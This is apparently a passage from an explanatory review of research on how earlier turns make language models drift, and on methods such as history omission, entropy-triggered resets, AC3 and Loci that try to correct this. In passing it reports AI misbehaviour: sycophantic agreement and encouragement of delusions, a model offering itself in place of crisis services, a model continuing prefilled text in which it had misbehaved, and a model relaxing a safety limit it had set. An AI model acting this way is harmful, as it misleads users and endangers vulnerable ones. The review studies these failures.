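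This large effect on the odds may not change the answer. If the odds of Thursday were 1 in 1,000, a tenfold increase would still leave the model answering Monday about 99% of the time. The effect would matter more in a close decision, such as which of two similar hotels to recommend.

Ding also blocked parts of the attention mechanism to find out how the old value reached the answer. In six of the models, stopping the answer from attending to the Thursday sentence made no difference, because the value had already spread to later text, including the correction itself, and reached the answer from there. In the other three, the answer drew directly on the old sentence. This helps explain why deleting text works better than steering a model's attention away from it. After a deletion, the model processes the remaining text afresh, so the deleted value can't spread to later text.

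*Unable to Forget* found a similar problem in larger commercial models from early 2025. Models read a stream of changing values for 46 categories, such as "visual art", and then had to give the latest value for each. The more often the values changed, the more often models gave an old one. Inserting "Forget all the previous updates" near the end improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points after 100 updates. When models made errors, they often gave values from just before that instruction. Telling models that a new session had started barely helped either. When asked, models could correctly explain that the answer was at the end, but they still got it wrong.

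The researchers got much better results by inserting a fake exchange in which the user asks for the current values, the assistant gives invented ones, and the user starts a new task with the remaining updates. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45. The old values were all still in the context, but they now looked like part of a finished task. Ordinary users usually can't insert such an exchange, though developers can. It also makes the model discount everything before the break, so it would be a poor way to drop one earlier detail and keep another, such as dropping the Captain and keeping the €1,500.

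*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that in all 39 models tested, old information interfered with recall of new information more than new information interfered with recall of old. More than 97% of the wrong answers came with no sign of uncertainty.

Naming the thing to be forgotten may also make matters worse. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, gave models instructions of the form "do not mention X" and found that X became more accessible straight afterwards, especially if a long or related text followed. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) didn't consistently find such a rebound. In its tests, a suppressed concept was easier to detect inside the network than one that never came up, but harder to detect than one the text mentioned. Users may do better to describe what they want, such as "a plain budget", without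 naming what they want the model to forget.

A trace inside the network is sometimes harmless, because the model can still keep the information out of its answers. In *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024), prompting failed to make models withhold specified knowledge, but fine-tuning succeeded. The fine-tuned models still formed the answer internally and suppressed it only in the final layer, which the researchers call pretending to forget. For the Lisbon user, this would be good enough if the suppression always worked.

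### When a retraction removes too much

A withdrawn claim can keep influencing a model. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) found that a retraction can also make models abandon conclusions that are still correct.

In the simplest task, the model chooses between three candidates. The rule is to choose whoever has priority or, if nobody does, whoever has the highest score. Candidate B has priority, and all ten open models chose B every time. The user then withdrew the statement that B had priority. In half of the cases another candidate had the highest score, and the models correctly switched 93.1% of the time. In the other half B had the highest score, so B was still the right answer, but the models chose it only 46.7% of the time. They appear to have dropped B because it no longer had priority, even though its score still justified the choice.

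On FOLIO, a set of logic problems, the figures were 81.3% when the answer should change and 30.9% when it shouldn't, although the models already found these problems hard. Letting the models write a brief reason before answering helped substantially, and raised the figure on the first task from 46.7% to 74.5%.

Telling the models to reconsider helped much less. In five of them, an instruction to review the remaining evidence improved accuracy by 3.2 percentage points on average when the answer should have stayed the same. A general request to be accurate improved it by 1.4 points.

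Suppose the Lisbon assistant has recommended a guesthouse because the user said it was next to the station. The guesthouse is also the cheapest option, so it may still be the best choice if the user then writes, "Sorry, I was wrong about the station." A model that drops it looks responsive but hasn't worked out what follows from the retraction. Shnaidman's experiment could not have detected this mistake, because the withdrawn claim was always false and moving away from it was always right.

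### Reminding the model repeatedly

If the effect of one request is too small or fades, a developer could have the software repeat the request. Dongre and colleagues found that reminders of the goal reduced drift, but they did not establish how long the benefit lasts. A small pilot presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 studied conversations in which users hold unsupported beliefs.

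In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues invented nine users and ran a 12-turn conversation with each user under each of three policies, 27 in all. The assistant received grounding messages at intervals under the first policy, a safety-minded persona once under the second, and nothing under the third. Two OpenAI models, which were not shown the added instructions, then scored how far the assistant had confirmed the user's beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4.

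Periodic grounding lowered the score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). But it did no better than the single instruction, with a difference of 0.03 points, well within the range of chance. With only nine users, the pilot could have missed a modest advantage, but it provides no reason to prefer repetition.

The scores may also partly reflect style. A simple classifier correctly identified the assistant's policy from its text alone 56% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, so the judging models may have been influenced by the same clues. Because the grounding messages came at intervals throughout the conversation, the pilot mostly tested whether they prevent drift, rather than whether they correct it once it has happened. A later section describes a short exchange that restored the intended persona in long coding sessions.

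## Experiments on removing or rewriting the conversation history

In Shnaidman's experiment, deleting the history restored the baseline every time, but the final question contained everything the model needed. Requests in real chats often depend on earlier details, such as the Lisbon user's €1,500 limit. Researchers have therefore tried to remove only the part of a conversation that makes the model's responses worse. The crudest methods choose which text to remove by who wrote it, while more selective ones try to identify which statements were wrong.

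### Dropping the assistant's own turns

Assistant omission removes the assistant's earlier replies from the conversation history but keeps the user's messages. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* on 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds, replacing each earlier reply with a short placeholder. They also tested three other ways of cutting the history. Four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, answered each message after the first, once with the full history and once with a reduced one. GPT-5 judged which reply was better and which stayed closer to the topic.

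The table counts the models that did about as well with the reduced history as with the full one.

| What the model reads before the new message | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| The last exchange only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| The user's messages only (assistant omission) | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

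Such drastic cuts do so little harm partly because 36.4% of the users' messages made sense on their own. But most of these conversations hadn't gone wrong, so the table mainly shows how much history a model can do without, and is much weaker evidence about whether removing history corrects drift.

A conversation about code in the study gives more direct evidence of harm. A user asked for a program that uses UMAP, a method for plotting complicated data, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead", referring to another method. The model introduced a bug by copying a UMAP setting into the new program when its earlier reply was in the context, but wrote correct code when that reply was left out.

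Huang and colleagues call this context pollution. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 look for it in 729 replies by GPT-5.2. It flagged 14.3% of the replies, and 39.3% of the conversations had at least one flagged reply. The most common kind was the same as contextual inertia, in which the model kept to its earlier approach although the user had corrected it or added a detail.

When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the problem disappeared in all 96 flagged cases. This was almost guaranteed, since a model can't repeat a mistake from a reply that is no longer in the conversation. But it suggests that conversation length alone didn't cause the problem, as Shnaidman also found. In one case GPT-5.2 apologised for the substituted text as though it had written it, calling it "unrelated garbage text".

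Omitting the assistant's earlier replies fails when the user refers to something in them. One user in the study asked for references and then wrote, "The second one is not working." Without its earlier list, the model can't identify the reference.

Omitting the assistant's messages also leaves the user's messages in place. In Shnaidman's experiment the false claim came from the user, so omission would have kept all three rounds of pressure and removed only the model's agreement. In the Lisbon chat it would delete the Captain's speeches and the €260 hotel but keep every message in which the user played along. Omission is therefore better suited to a misreading by the assistant than to sycophancy.

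### Resetting when uncertainty jumps

Omission makes the same cut at every turn, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, instead wait for a sign that the model is confused. Their signal is the entropy of its next-token probabilities:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Suppose a model is about to write a hotel price. If it gives one price a probability of 90% and another 10%, the entropy is 0.33. If it gives four prices 25% each, the entropy is 1.39. ERGO averages the entropy over all the tokens in a reply and compares that average with the previous reply's. A rise from 0.30 to 0.55 would trigger a reset for GPT-4o mini, which has a threshold of 0.2, but not for GPT-4o, which has a threshold of 0.3.

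When a reset happens, the model rewrites all the user's messages so far as a single request. A fresh copy of the model answers that request with no other history, and the conversation continues from there without the assistant's earlier replies.

Khalid and colleagues used Laban and Hayashi's test, in which the model receives an instruction in pieces. GPT-4o's average score over five tasks rose from 51.4 to 75.6, close to the 79.2 it gets when all the pieces are in one message. Across five models, scores averaged 56.6% higher than in ordinary conversations. The models' best runs improved by 24.7%, and the gap between good and bad runs shrank by 35.3%.

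These gains look too large for the number of resets. GPT-4o reset about once every 51 user messages, and a conversation had about six user messages, so roughly one conversation in eight or nine included a reset. Even if each reset had turned a complete failure into a success, the score would have risen by only about 12 points, half the reported 24. The researchers took their comparison scores from Laban and Hayashi's paper and didn't run the ordinary conversations again, so part of the gain probably reflects differences between the two sets of runs.

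A comparison of different reset triggers is more convincing. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote software commands, resets triggered by entropy raised its score by 12.5 points, compared with 8.5 for resets at fixed intervals and 4.5 for random resets, even though the entropy trigger used fewer resets. Good timing therefore seems to help, although each test had only 50 questions. On database queries, the entropy trigger also beat fixed intervals, but it used more than twice as many resets, so that result is weak evidence about timing.

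The signal can fail because a model can assign a high probability to a wrong word. A model playing the Captain, for example, may give "aye" a probability close to 1. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, and OpenAI's API gave the researchers these for only the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

### Rebuilding the task from the user's messages

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), from the University of California, San Diego and Microsoft Research, adds a check on whether the assistant's earlier work was good. Its method, AC3, runs a separate model called the analyzer before the assistant replies.

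The analyzer first reads only the user's messages and the system prompt, and writes a specification of what the user wants. It then reads the whole conversation and lists where the assistant's work fits the specification and where it doesn't. For the engineering memo that the assistant mistook for a board paper, the specification would be "postmortem for engineers", and the analyzer should flag the pitch to the board as a mismatch.

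AC3 can then change the context in three ways. Augment adds the analysis and removes nothing. Reset replaces the conversation with the specification, the work the analyzer approved and the user's latest message. Rewrite has a model write a new version of the conversation around the specification. Reset and Rewrite act only if the analyzer finds a problem. The default version, Gated Reset, also leaves the first message or two alone and resets at most three times per conversation.

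The researchers tested GPT-5 mini on Laban and Hayashi's split instructions. They regenerated only the last reply in each failed conversation, so the test measures recovery rather than prevention. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Maths | Code | Database queries | Software commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 60.0 | 15.8 | 4.0 | 34.8 |
| ERGO | 80.0 | 43.9 | 12.0 | 43.5–52.2 |
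| AC3, Augment | 80.0 | 52.6 | 32.0 | 47.8 |
| AC3, Reset | 75.0 | 57.9 | 48.0 | 52.2 |
| AC3, Gated Reset | 80.0 | 64.4 | 38.7 | 61.3 |
| Assistant omission | 85.0 | 73.7 | 32.0 | 82.6 |

Omitting the assistant's turns does very well here because the user's messages contain the whole task. It is a natural upper benchmark for the other methods. On code, omission scored 57.9 points more than the full history and Gated Reset scored 48.6 more, closing 84% of the gap. Gated Reset closed 80% of the gap on maths and 55% on software commands, and it beat omission on database queries.

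Each column covers at most 25 conversations, and the first row is low by design because the researchers picked conversations in which the full history usually led to failure. Tests on complete sets of about 100 problems give better estimates of what Reset adds. With a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, it raised accuracy on these sets from 56.1% to 75.7% for database queries and from 83% to 92% for code.

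The maths result is doubtful for another reason. In a larger run with other models, 47% of the analyzer's notes on maths problems already contained the answer, so the analyzer was partly solving the problems for the assistant. AC3 brought no gain on the remaining maths problems. The notes almost never contained the answer for code or database queries.

Summarizing the history without checking it for errors didn't help. When a model wrote faithful summaries of the database conversations, accuracy was 53.3% with one model call per turn and 47.7% with two, compared with 56.1% for the full history. The model wasn't told to look for errors and didn't point any out in 340 summaries, so the summaries kept the wrong approach. Huang and colleagues' summaries did better, perhaps because they were only one sentence long, which left little room for a wrong approach, and because fewer of the conversations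 contained one.

### A reviewer can be misled too

The analyzer works better when it writes the specification without access to the assistant's turns. When those turns were included, accuracy with Augment fell from 80% to 40% on maths, from 53% to 11% on code and from 32% to 8% on database queries. On maths and code, that is worse than using no analyzer. Telling the analyzer to rely only on what the user had said didn't make up the difference. These are single runs on small samples, but the drops are large and consistent with the poor results of verbal resets.

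The same thing could happen when a drifted assistant writes a short summary for the user to paste into a new chat, so it is safer for the user to write the summary or at least check it.

AC3 is also much less selective than described. The researchers inserted one true and one false statement into each of 126 conversations, both in the assistant's voice. Reset removed the false statement in 123 of them, but it usually removed the true one too. In another set of conversations, it kept only 5 of 66 assistant-written passages and none of those that had been helping. Since Reset keeps almost none of the assistant's good work, the benefit therefore comes from restating the task.

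That loss matters most when the assistant uses tools. In the τ²-bench test, an agent has to fix a customer's phone problem by running diagnostic checks, whose results appear only in the assistant's turns. When those turns were omitted, all three models scored 0% because they kept repeating the same checks until they ran out of steps.

| Method | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
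| Full history | 68.4% | 70.2% | 78.9% |
| AC3, Gated Reset | 57.9% | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| AC3, Rewrite | 47.4% | 57.9% | 66.7% |
| AC3, Augment | 47.4% | 50.9% | 57.9% |
| Assistant omission | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No version of AC3 did better than keeping the full history. With 19 tasks run three times each, Gated Reset's shortfall could be due to chance, but Augment's is too large. Augment deletes nothing, so adding commentary can evidently hurt performance by itself.

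On real chats, a GPT-5 mini judge preferred AC3's replies to those from omission or the full history in 72% to 92% of comparisons. But in one check, three other judges preferred omission to Reset on the same replies, so those percentages may reflect the judge's preferences more than the method's quality. AC3 also needs two or three extra model calls for each turn it analyses.

### Finding the inference that went wrong

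A more precise method should be possible, because most of what an assistant says is harmless even in a failed conversation. AC3 removed 111 passages one at a time and regenerated the last reply each time. The average removal made almost no difference, but a few made a large difference.

*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents Loci, a method meant to find the mistaken inferences in an assistant's list of what the user wants. In the paper's example, a user looking for a flight says "Not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records the opposite, that the flight must leave before 6 p.m. It proposes an afternoon flight, and the user rejects it. The rejection shows that something is wrong, but not which inference caused it.

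Loci considers each remaining flight in turn and asks which inferences would have to be wrong if the user wanted that one. The score of an inference is the total probability of the flights it rules out:

*c*ᵢ = Σ *b*(*x*), over all flights *x* that inference *i* excludes

Here *b*(*x*) is the probability that the user wants flight *x*. Loci calculates it by multiplying one weight per inference. If the flight fits the inference, the weight is *ρ*, the assumed reliability of an inference. If it doesn't fit, the weight is 1 − *ρ* times a factor for how likely that particular mistake is. Loci then divides each flight's product by the total for all the flights to get a probability.

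Suppose the assistant has recorded three inferences: before 6 p.m., no stops, and under €200. Let *ρ* be 0.9, without the extra factor, and let all four remaining flights be equally likely at the start.

| Flight | Departs | Stops | Price | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19:00 | None | €150 | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 32% |
| B | 20:00 | None | €190 | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 32% |
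| C | 15:00 | One | €120 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 32% |
| D | 21:00 | One | €140 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 4% |

The inference about the time excludes flights A, B and D, so its score is 68%. The inference about stops excludes C and D and scores 36%. The price limit excludes nothing and scores zero. The scores can add up to more than 100% because several inferences may be wrong at once. If the user wanted flight D, for example, the inferences about time and stops would both be wrong.

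The system then compares the highest score with two thresholds. It keeps the inference if the score is below both, removes it if the score is above both, and asks the user if the score is between them. With thresholds of 30% and 80%, it would ask, "Do you need to leave before 6 p.m.?" The user would say no, and the system would delete that inference and check the one about stops in the same way.

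Morosini and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which Llama 3.1 8B asks yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden animal, food, object or place. After a wrong guess, they counted how many more questions, checks and wrong guesses the model needed to reach the right answer. With Loci, the model needed an average of 8.1, compared with 20.2 when it checked the most recent inferences first and 41.8 when it started again from nothing. Loci reduced this total by 46% to 79% compared with the best alternative for each subject.

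Loci's scores worked better than asking the same Llama model which of its inferences to check. When the system checked every suspect inference with the user, recovery was 41% cheaper with Loci's scores than with the model's own diagnosis. This is similar to the result with the AC3 analyzer, and is a good reason to keep the repair separate from the model that made the mistake.

Starting over doesn't always take so much extra work. In a second test, the assistant had to work out a customer's requirements, such as a cheap hotel in the east of a city. Restarting took 3.2 further exchanges and Loci took 2.6. It worked even better to remove every suspected inference without checking it, because the customer could restate a lost requirement in one reply.

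Loci needs a complete list of what the user might want, which exists for flights but not for the tone of a conversation. It also assumes that the user's wishes stay the same, so if the user has changed their mind about leaving in the evening, Loci will treat a correct inference as a mistake. Its tests also assumed that checks were always reliable, but real users sometimes misread a question.

### Separating a digression and adding a plan

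With branching, users don't have to search the history later for messages that caused drift. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari, 2025) describes how a programmer can save a checkpoint, explore an idea on a separate branch, and return to the main conversation without the branch's messages. The programmer can copy any useful ones back.

In 30 invented software conversations, removing the digressions cut the context for the final question from 31 messages to 13. A GPT-4 judge gave the replies 8.67 out of 10, compared with 8.46 when the digressions stayed in (a 2.5% improvement). Nine conversations showed no change. The gain was largest, at 13.2%, when the digressions conflicted with the original plan or had little to do with it. But the researchers knew in advance where each digression would start, whereas the Lisbon user had no reason to save a checkpoint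 before the sea captain joke.

ReIn, by Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026), uses an outside model to check a customer-service conversation for signs of trouble, such as an ambiguous request or one that the service can't fulfil. If the model finds any, it inserts a recovery plan into the assistant's reasoning before the next reply, without deleting any of the conversation.

The plans changed what the assistant did. Without them, success was close to zero for ambiguous requests and about 20% for unsupported ones. With them, it rose substantially with every outside model the researchers tried. The near-zero rate is a little unfair because success on ambiguous requests required filing an internal error report, which the original instructions never mentioned. When the plan only called for an opening apology and included no tool to use, none of the assistant's responses counted as a success. ReIn therefore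 shows that a plan can lead to a particular action, but not that adding one removes the influence of earlier turns.

### What users can do themselves

Chat users can't run most of these systems, but the products offer simpler ways to change what the model reads. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT* tells users to select "New chat" to start fresh. In February 2023, Microsoft forced frequent restarts by limiting its Bing chatbot to five turns per session, after long conversations had produced strange and hostile replies. The limit kept conversations from drifting very far, but it cut off people who were getting useful help.

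Editing an earlier message is more selective. In ChatGPT, this starts a separate version of the conversation from that point, according to a reply in *New chat spin off from a response*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) similarly says that users can edit and retry earlier messages, even after Claude has ended a conversation. The Lisbon user could replace the joke about the captain with the request for a budget. The new version would keep the flights and the €1,500 limit but leave out the Captain.

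ChatGPT also has a "Branch in new chat" command. The new chat includes the whole history up to the message the user selects, according to Ars Technica's *ChatGPT’s new branching feature is a good reminder* (2025). Branching from the latest message would therefore keep the Captain in the history, so the user has to select a message from before the game.

Coding tools give users the most control over the conversation history. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, its programming agent, recommends clearing the session after two failed corrections and writing a better first request based on what the user has learned. It says a clean session "almost always outperforms" a long one full of corrections. This advice comes from the company's experience, not a published experiment, but it fits the evidence from split instructions.

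Claude Code can also rewind to any earlier request, restoring the conversation, the code or both. Restoring only the conversation lets a programmer discard a confused discussion and keep the current code. Rewinding doesn't undo changes made outside the tool's own file editor, such as deletions made by a command. A user can also have Claude summarize only the part of a session before or after a chosen message. For reviews, the guide suggests using a separate agent that sees the changes and the criteria but not the reasoning behind the changes, much as AC3 hides the assistant's turns from its analyzer.

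None of this helps if the unwanted material has reached the product's memory, which the user has to clear separately. OpenAI warns that switching off saved memories doesn't delete those already stored. If the user switches off the use of past chats, OpenAI schedules the details drawn from them for deletion within 30 days, but the chats stay in the history.

An unpersonalized temporary chat is a simpler way to get a single clean conversation. According to Notebookcheck, ChatGPT's safety features may still draw on earlier conversations in rare cases, so starting a new chat doesn't necessarily keep a serious warning sign from being considered.

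### How much to remove

Methods that remove more of the conversation are more likely to return the model to its baseline, but they also discard more useful material along with the drift. How much that loss matters depends mainly on how easily somebody can replace the material. The Lisbon user can retype the basic facts in a few seconds, so a new chat is probably the best choice. An agent that has spent forty steps diagnosing a phone can't recover its results so easily. In that case, it makes more sense to question one suspicious inference or rewind a few steps, and accept some risk that an old mistake will stay in the context.

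## Tests on real conversations that have already drifted

Most of the experiments so far used conversations that researchers had written, assembled or simulated. Anthropic and ContextEcho used conversations that people had held for their own reasons. Anthropic had newer models continue chats in which an older model had sometimes responded badly, and did not add a request to start over. ContextEcho interrupted long coding sessions with an unrelated question, so its main measurements come after a change of topic.

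### Continuing an older model's conversation

Claude users can send a conversation to Anthropic through a feedback button. In a December 2025 post on users' wellbeing, Anthropic described a test built from such conversations, in which users had talked about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm. The test was prefilled, meaning that a newer model continued from replies that older Claude models had written. Anthropic compares changing direction in such a conversation to steering a ship that is already moving.

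The table compares the results with those from two other tests on the same subject. In the single-message test, the model answers one request that clearly signals risk. In the simulated test, another model plays the user, and the tested model writes every reply itself. Each figure is the share of appropriate responses.

| Model | Single message | Simulated conversation | Older model's conversation |
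|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |

All three models handled single messages almost perfectly, but Opus 4.1 could put only just over a third of the older conversations back on track.

Opus 4.5 did slightly better with an older model's conversation than with a simulated one. This doesn't mean that a bad start helped, because the tests use different conversations and the simulated score has a 10-point margin of error. The single-message column is the closest baseline, but it is a rough one because it doesn't use the same messages in a clean context.

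The rise from 36% to 91% is good evidence that a developer can change how well its models recover. Anthropic ran these tests without the system prompt that its chat product uses, so the improvement must come from the models. The scores don't show which part of training was responsible.

Some accounts of the test may give 70% for Opus 4.5, because the post originally did. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (its published report on the model's tests), Anthropic says that this lower figure came from an earlier version of Opus 4.5 and that it has since corrected the post.

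### Correcting flattery

Anthropic used the same method to test recovery from sycophancy. Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, "course-corrected appropriately" 37% of the time, compared with 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 10% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic sees significant room for improvement but calls Haiku's result relatively strong.

Anthropic believes Haiku did better because its training emphasised pushing back, which testers sometimes found excessive. The company reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5 and thinks this probably explains the low score. A friendlier model may be less likely to contradict what it appears to have just said.

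Opus 4.5 was much better at avoiding sycophancy in the first place. In another test, one Claude model played a user over dozens of exchanges and a second model graded the conversation. All three 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions. Preventing drift and recovering from it are therefore separate abilities.

It is less clear why Opus 4.5 recovered in 91% of the self-harm conversations but only 10% of the others. One possible reason is that a model can improve a conversation about self-harm by adding something, such as a question about the user's safety or a helpline number, whereas correcting flattery requires it to retract something it said earlier. A model continuing the Lisbon chat, for example, would have to say that its hotel recommendation was bad.

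Anthropic gave the models a broad set of older chats and didn't select those with sycophantic replies. Some may have contained nothing to correct, so the score doesn't mean that Opus 4.5 kept flattering the user in the other 90%. The models also had to notice the problem unprompted, and they might do considerably better after a user writes, "Stop agreeing with me."

### The tests in 2026

Anthropic repeated the self-harm test on Opus 4.6, which got the highest score so far, though its lead over Opus 4.5 was within the margin of error. Its replies were shorter and more direct when it recommended help, which may suit someone who feels overwhelmed.

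The results for Sonnet 4.6 are a good reason not to rely on these scores alone. The model scored better than recent models, but experts at Anthropic who read the conversations found new problems that the automated grading didn't cover. Sonnet 4.6 sometimes mentioned crisis services late or not at all, offered itself as an alternative to a helpline, asked for inappropriate details about injuries, and agreed with users' fears about seeking help. Anthropic rewrote the system prompt for its chat product, which appears to have reduced these problems to about the level of Sonnet 4.5.

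Anthropic's self-harm results for Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, cover single messages and simulated conversations but not the prefilled test. According to Anthropic (2026), Fable 5 responded appropriately in 58% of simulated conversations without a system prompt and 96% with the chat product's system prompt. Anthropic reports 60% and 94% for Fable 5.1 in that model's system card.

These scores are much lower than Opus 4.5's 86%, but the test has changed, so scores from different system cards are a poor guide to progress. *Section 8*, an online summary that mentions updated graders, reports that Opus 4.6 scored 82% in its own system card and 64% in a later comparison. It also lists 94% for Mythos Preview, which scored 70% in the Fable 5 card.

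Comparisons within one card are safer. A system prompt raised Fable 5.1's score by 34 points, so a developer who builds on the model without similar instructions may get much worse behaviour. But those instructions are there from the first message, so the result is about preventing drift and doesn't show that they would fix a conversation that has already gone wrong.

Newer models are not always better at changing course. Anthropic found that Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, was more willing than other recent Claude models to continue prefilled text in which it had apparently misbehaved on its own initiative. The UK's AI Security Institute found the same.

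Anthropic's reviewers also found that when users asked Mythos 5 to "start fresh" in simulated conversations about violent extremism, it kept taking their earlier messages into account. This is the right response when those messages are evidence of harmful intent, as with the user who wanted to steal their grandmother's money. Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, was less reliable at this, and Anthropic reports that it sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

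The simulated conversations may be too short to reveal some failures. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, such test conversations tend to be relatively short. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

Conversations that users send in are valuable because they record real failures. They can't show how common those failures are, since people who press a feedback button are not a random sample of users. Anthropic also chose the conversations, wrote the grading criteria and tested its own models. Differences between models that continued the same conversations are probably more reliable than any single percentage.

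### Asking coding agents an unrelated question

*ContextEcho* provides evidence from much longer conversations, with models from ten organisations. It uses 57 coding and writing sessions from 29 volunteers who had used Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI for their own work. Each session contains between 28 and 2,484 user messages, and the agent takes many more steps as it reads files, runs commands and edits code.

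To measure drift without disturbing a session, the researchers copied its history up to a chosen point, gave the copy to a model, asked it a question, and discarded the copy. The question began by asking the model to "set the coding task aside for a moment". The main set had five questions, including what the model's favourite programming language was and whether it ever got tired of helping with bugs.

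Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers from 0 to 3 without being told which history the model had been given. An answer such as "I don't have personal preferences" scored 3, while a plain commitment to Python scored 0. For comparison, the researchers replaced the session with meaningless filler of the same length and number of turns.

gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

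The researchers tested 23 models on a single Claude Code session of 9,643 steps, and they tested nearly all of the models at 12 points in the session. The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the models. The table shows seven of the 23.

| Model | After filler | After real session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
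| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.35 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

A gap near zero can mean that a model stayed reserved or that it had little reserve to begin with. Llama 3.3 70B kept its usual reserve after the coding session, but Opus 4.1 talked freely about its preferences even after filler. Its low starting score may explain most of its lack of drift, which the researchers treat as a puzzle.

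The request to set the coding aside doesn't seem to have restored the model's usual manner. After the real session, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.66 with that sentence and 0.92 without it. The difference came mostly from two of the five questions, so it is weak evidence that the request did harm.

The same histories also often made replies longer, which matters more to most users than whether an assistant admits to liking Python. When the researchers asked for a single command with no introduction, Sonnet 4.5 typically wrote about seven times as much after a real session as after filler. Several models from other companies also wrote far more. Models followed stricter requests more reliably. Sonnet 4.6 still gave a one-word answer or an exact piece of JSON, a data format, when asked for one.

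Models that had read the recent session chose more accurate details for their next action than models that had read an unrelated session, mainly when continuing the same kind of task. A programmer who cleared the history to restore the assistant's manner would lose that benefit.

### Drift that appears within a few steps

Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step. Haiku 4.5 reached 0.64 by the fifth step, and Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.04 at the fifth step to 0.68 at the 25th. Across all 57 sessions, which the researchers tested mainly with Claude Sonnet 5, drift was already present at the first measurement and then declined slightly.

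Thousands of further steps added almost nothing, which counts against the accumulation account for this kind of drift. Shuffling a session or replacing it with a stranger's produced almost the same shift, so the models seem to respond to being in the middle of real work of any kind.

The models may also copy the assistant whose session they are reading. All 23 read a session written by Claude, and most came from other companies, so for those models this was a kind of prefilled test. In the wider set of sessions, Claude Code sessions produced about twice as much drift in the same model as Codex sessions did. The researchers don't claim that the tool caused the difference, and they haven't tested whether each of the 23 models drifts in its own sessions.

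Compaction made no reliable difference. Over 169 compactions, the average gap changed by −0.03, within the 0.08 the researchers had decided in advance to count as no meaningful change. This makes sense if any real work produces the shift, because a summary of coding is still about coding. The measurements could also have missed a brief reset, because in the main session the researchers took their next copy 100 steps after each compaction, and some models drifted within 25 steps.

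In September 2026 the researchers tested three newer models on ten sessions. Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, the largest in the study, while Fable 5.1 had a gap of 0.16 and GPT-6 had a gap of 0.01. Drift evidently persists in some newer models, though others show very little of it.

### Disagreement among judges

The smaller gaps depend on which model scores the answers. With Sonnet 4.6 scoring, Sonnet 5's average gap over the 57 sessions was 0.17. When the researchers used five models from different families, the gaps ranged from 0.17 down to −0.12, and the negative figure would mean that real work made Sonnet 5 slightly more reserved. The five models' combined estimate was 0.04, about 1% of the scale.

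Fable 5.1's gap of 0.16 comes from the same judge and is about as large as the disagreements between judges, so it is not good evidence that Fable 5.1 drifts. Opus 5's gap is too large for such disagreements to explain. The judges also agreed on the ranking of several models, and all found more drift in Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8.

A check that didn't use a judge supports the larger findings. The researchers counted features of the answers in the main session, such as hedging phrases, expressions of preference and length. The answers that differed most on these counts also tended to be the ones Sonnet 4.6 marked as drifted.

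### A short reminder

The researchers then tried to restore the assistant's usual manner by inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens before the question. In the first message, the user reminds the model that it is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, no continuity between sessions and no opinions about the user. In the second, the user asks for commands on a single line with no introduction and gives an example. A scripted assistant reply follows each message.

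With this exchange in place, nearly all the models scored close to 3. The researchers also tested several alternatives on Sonnet 5, using ten sessions. Three of the alternatives were placebos with the same structure as the reminder, but they contained nothing about the model's identity.

| Added to the session | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebo asking for short headings | 1.90 |
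| Placebo asking for unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo asking for numbered lists | 2.16 |
| The reminder | 2.91 |
| The reminder's instructions, before the session and again before the question | 2.99 |

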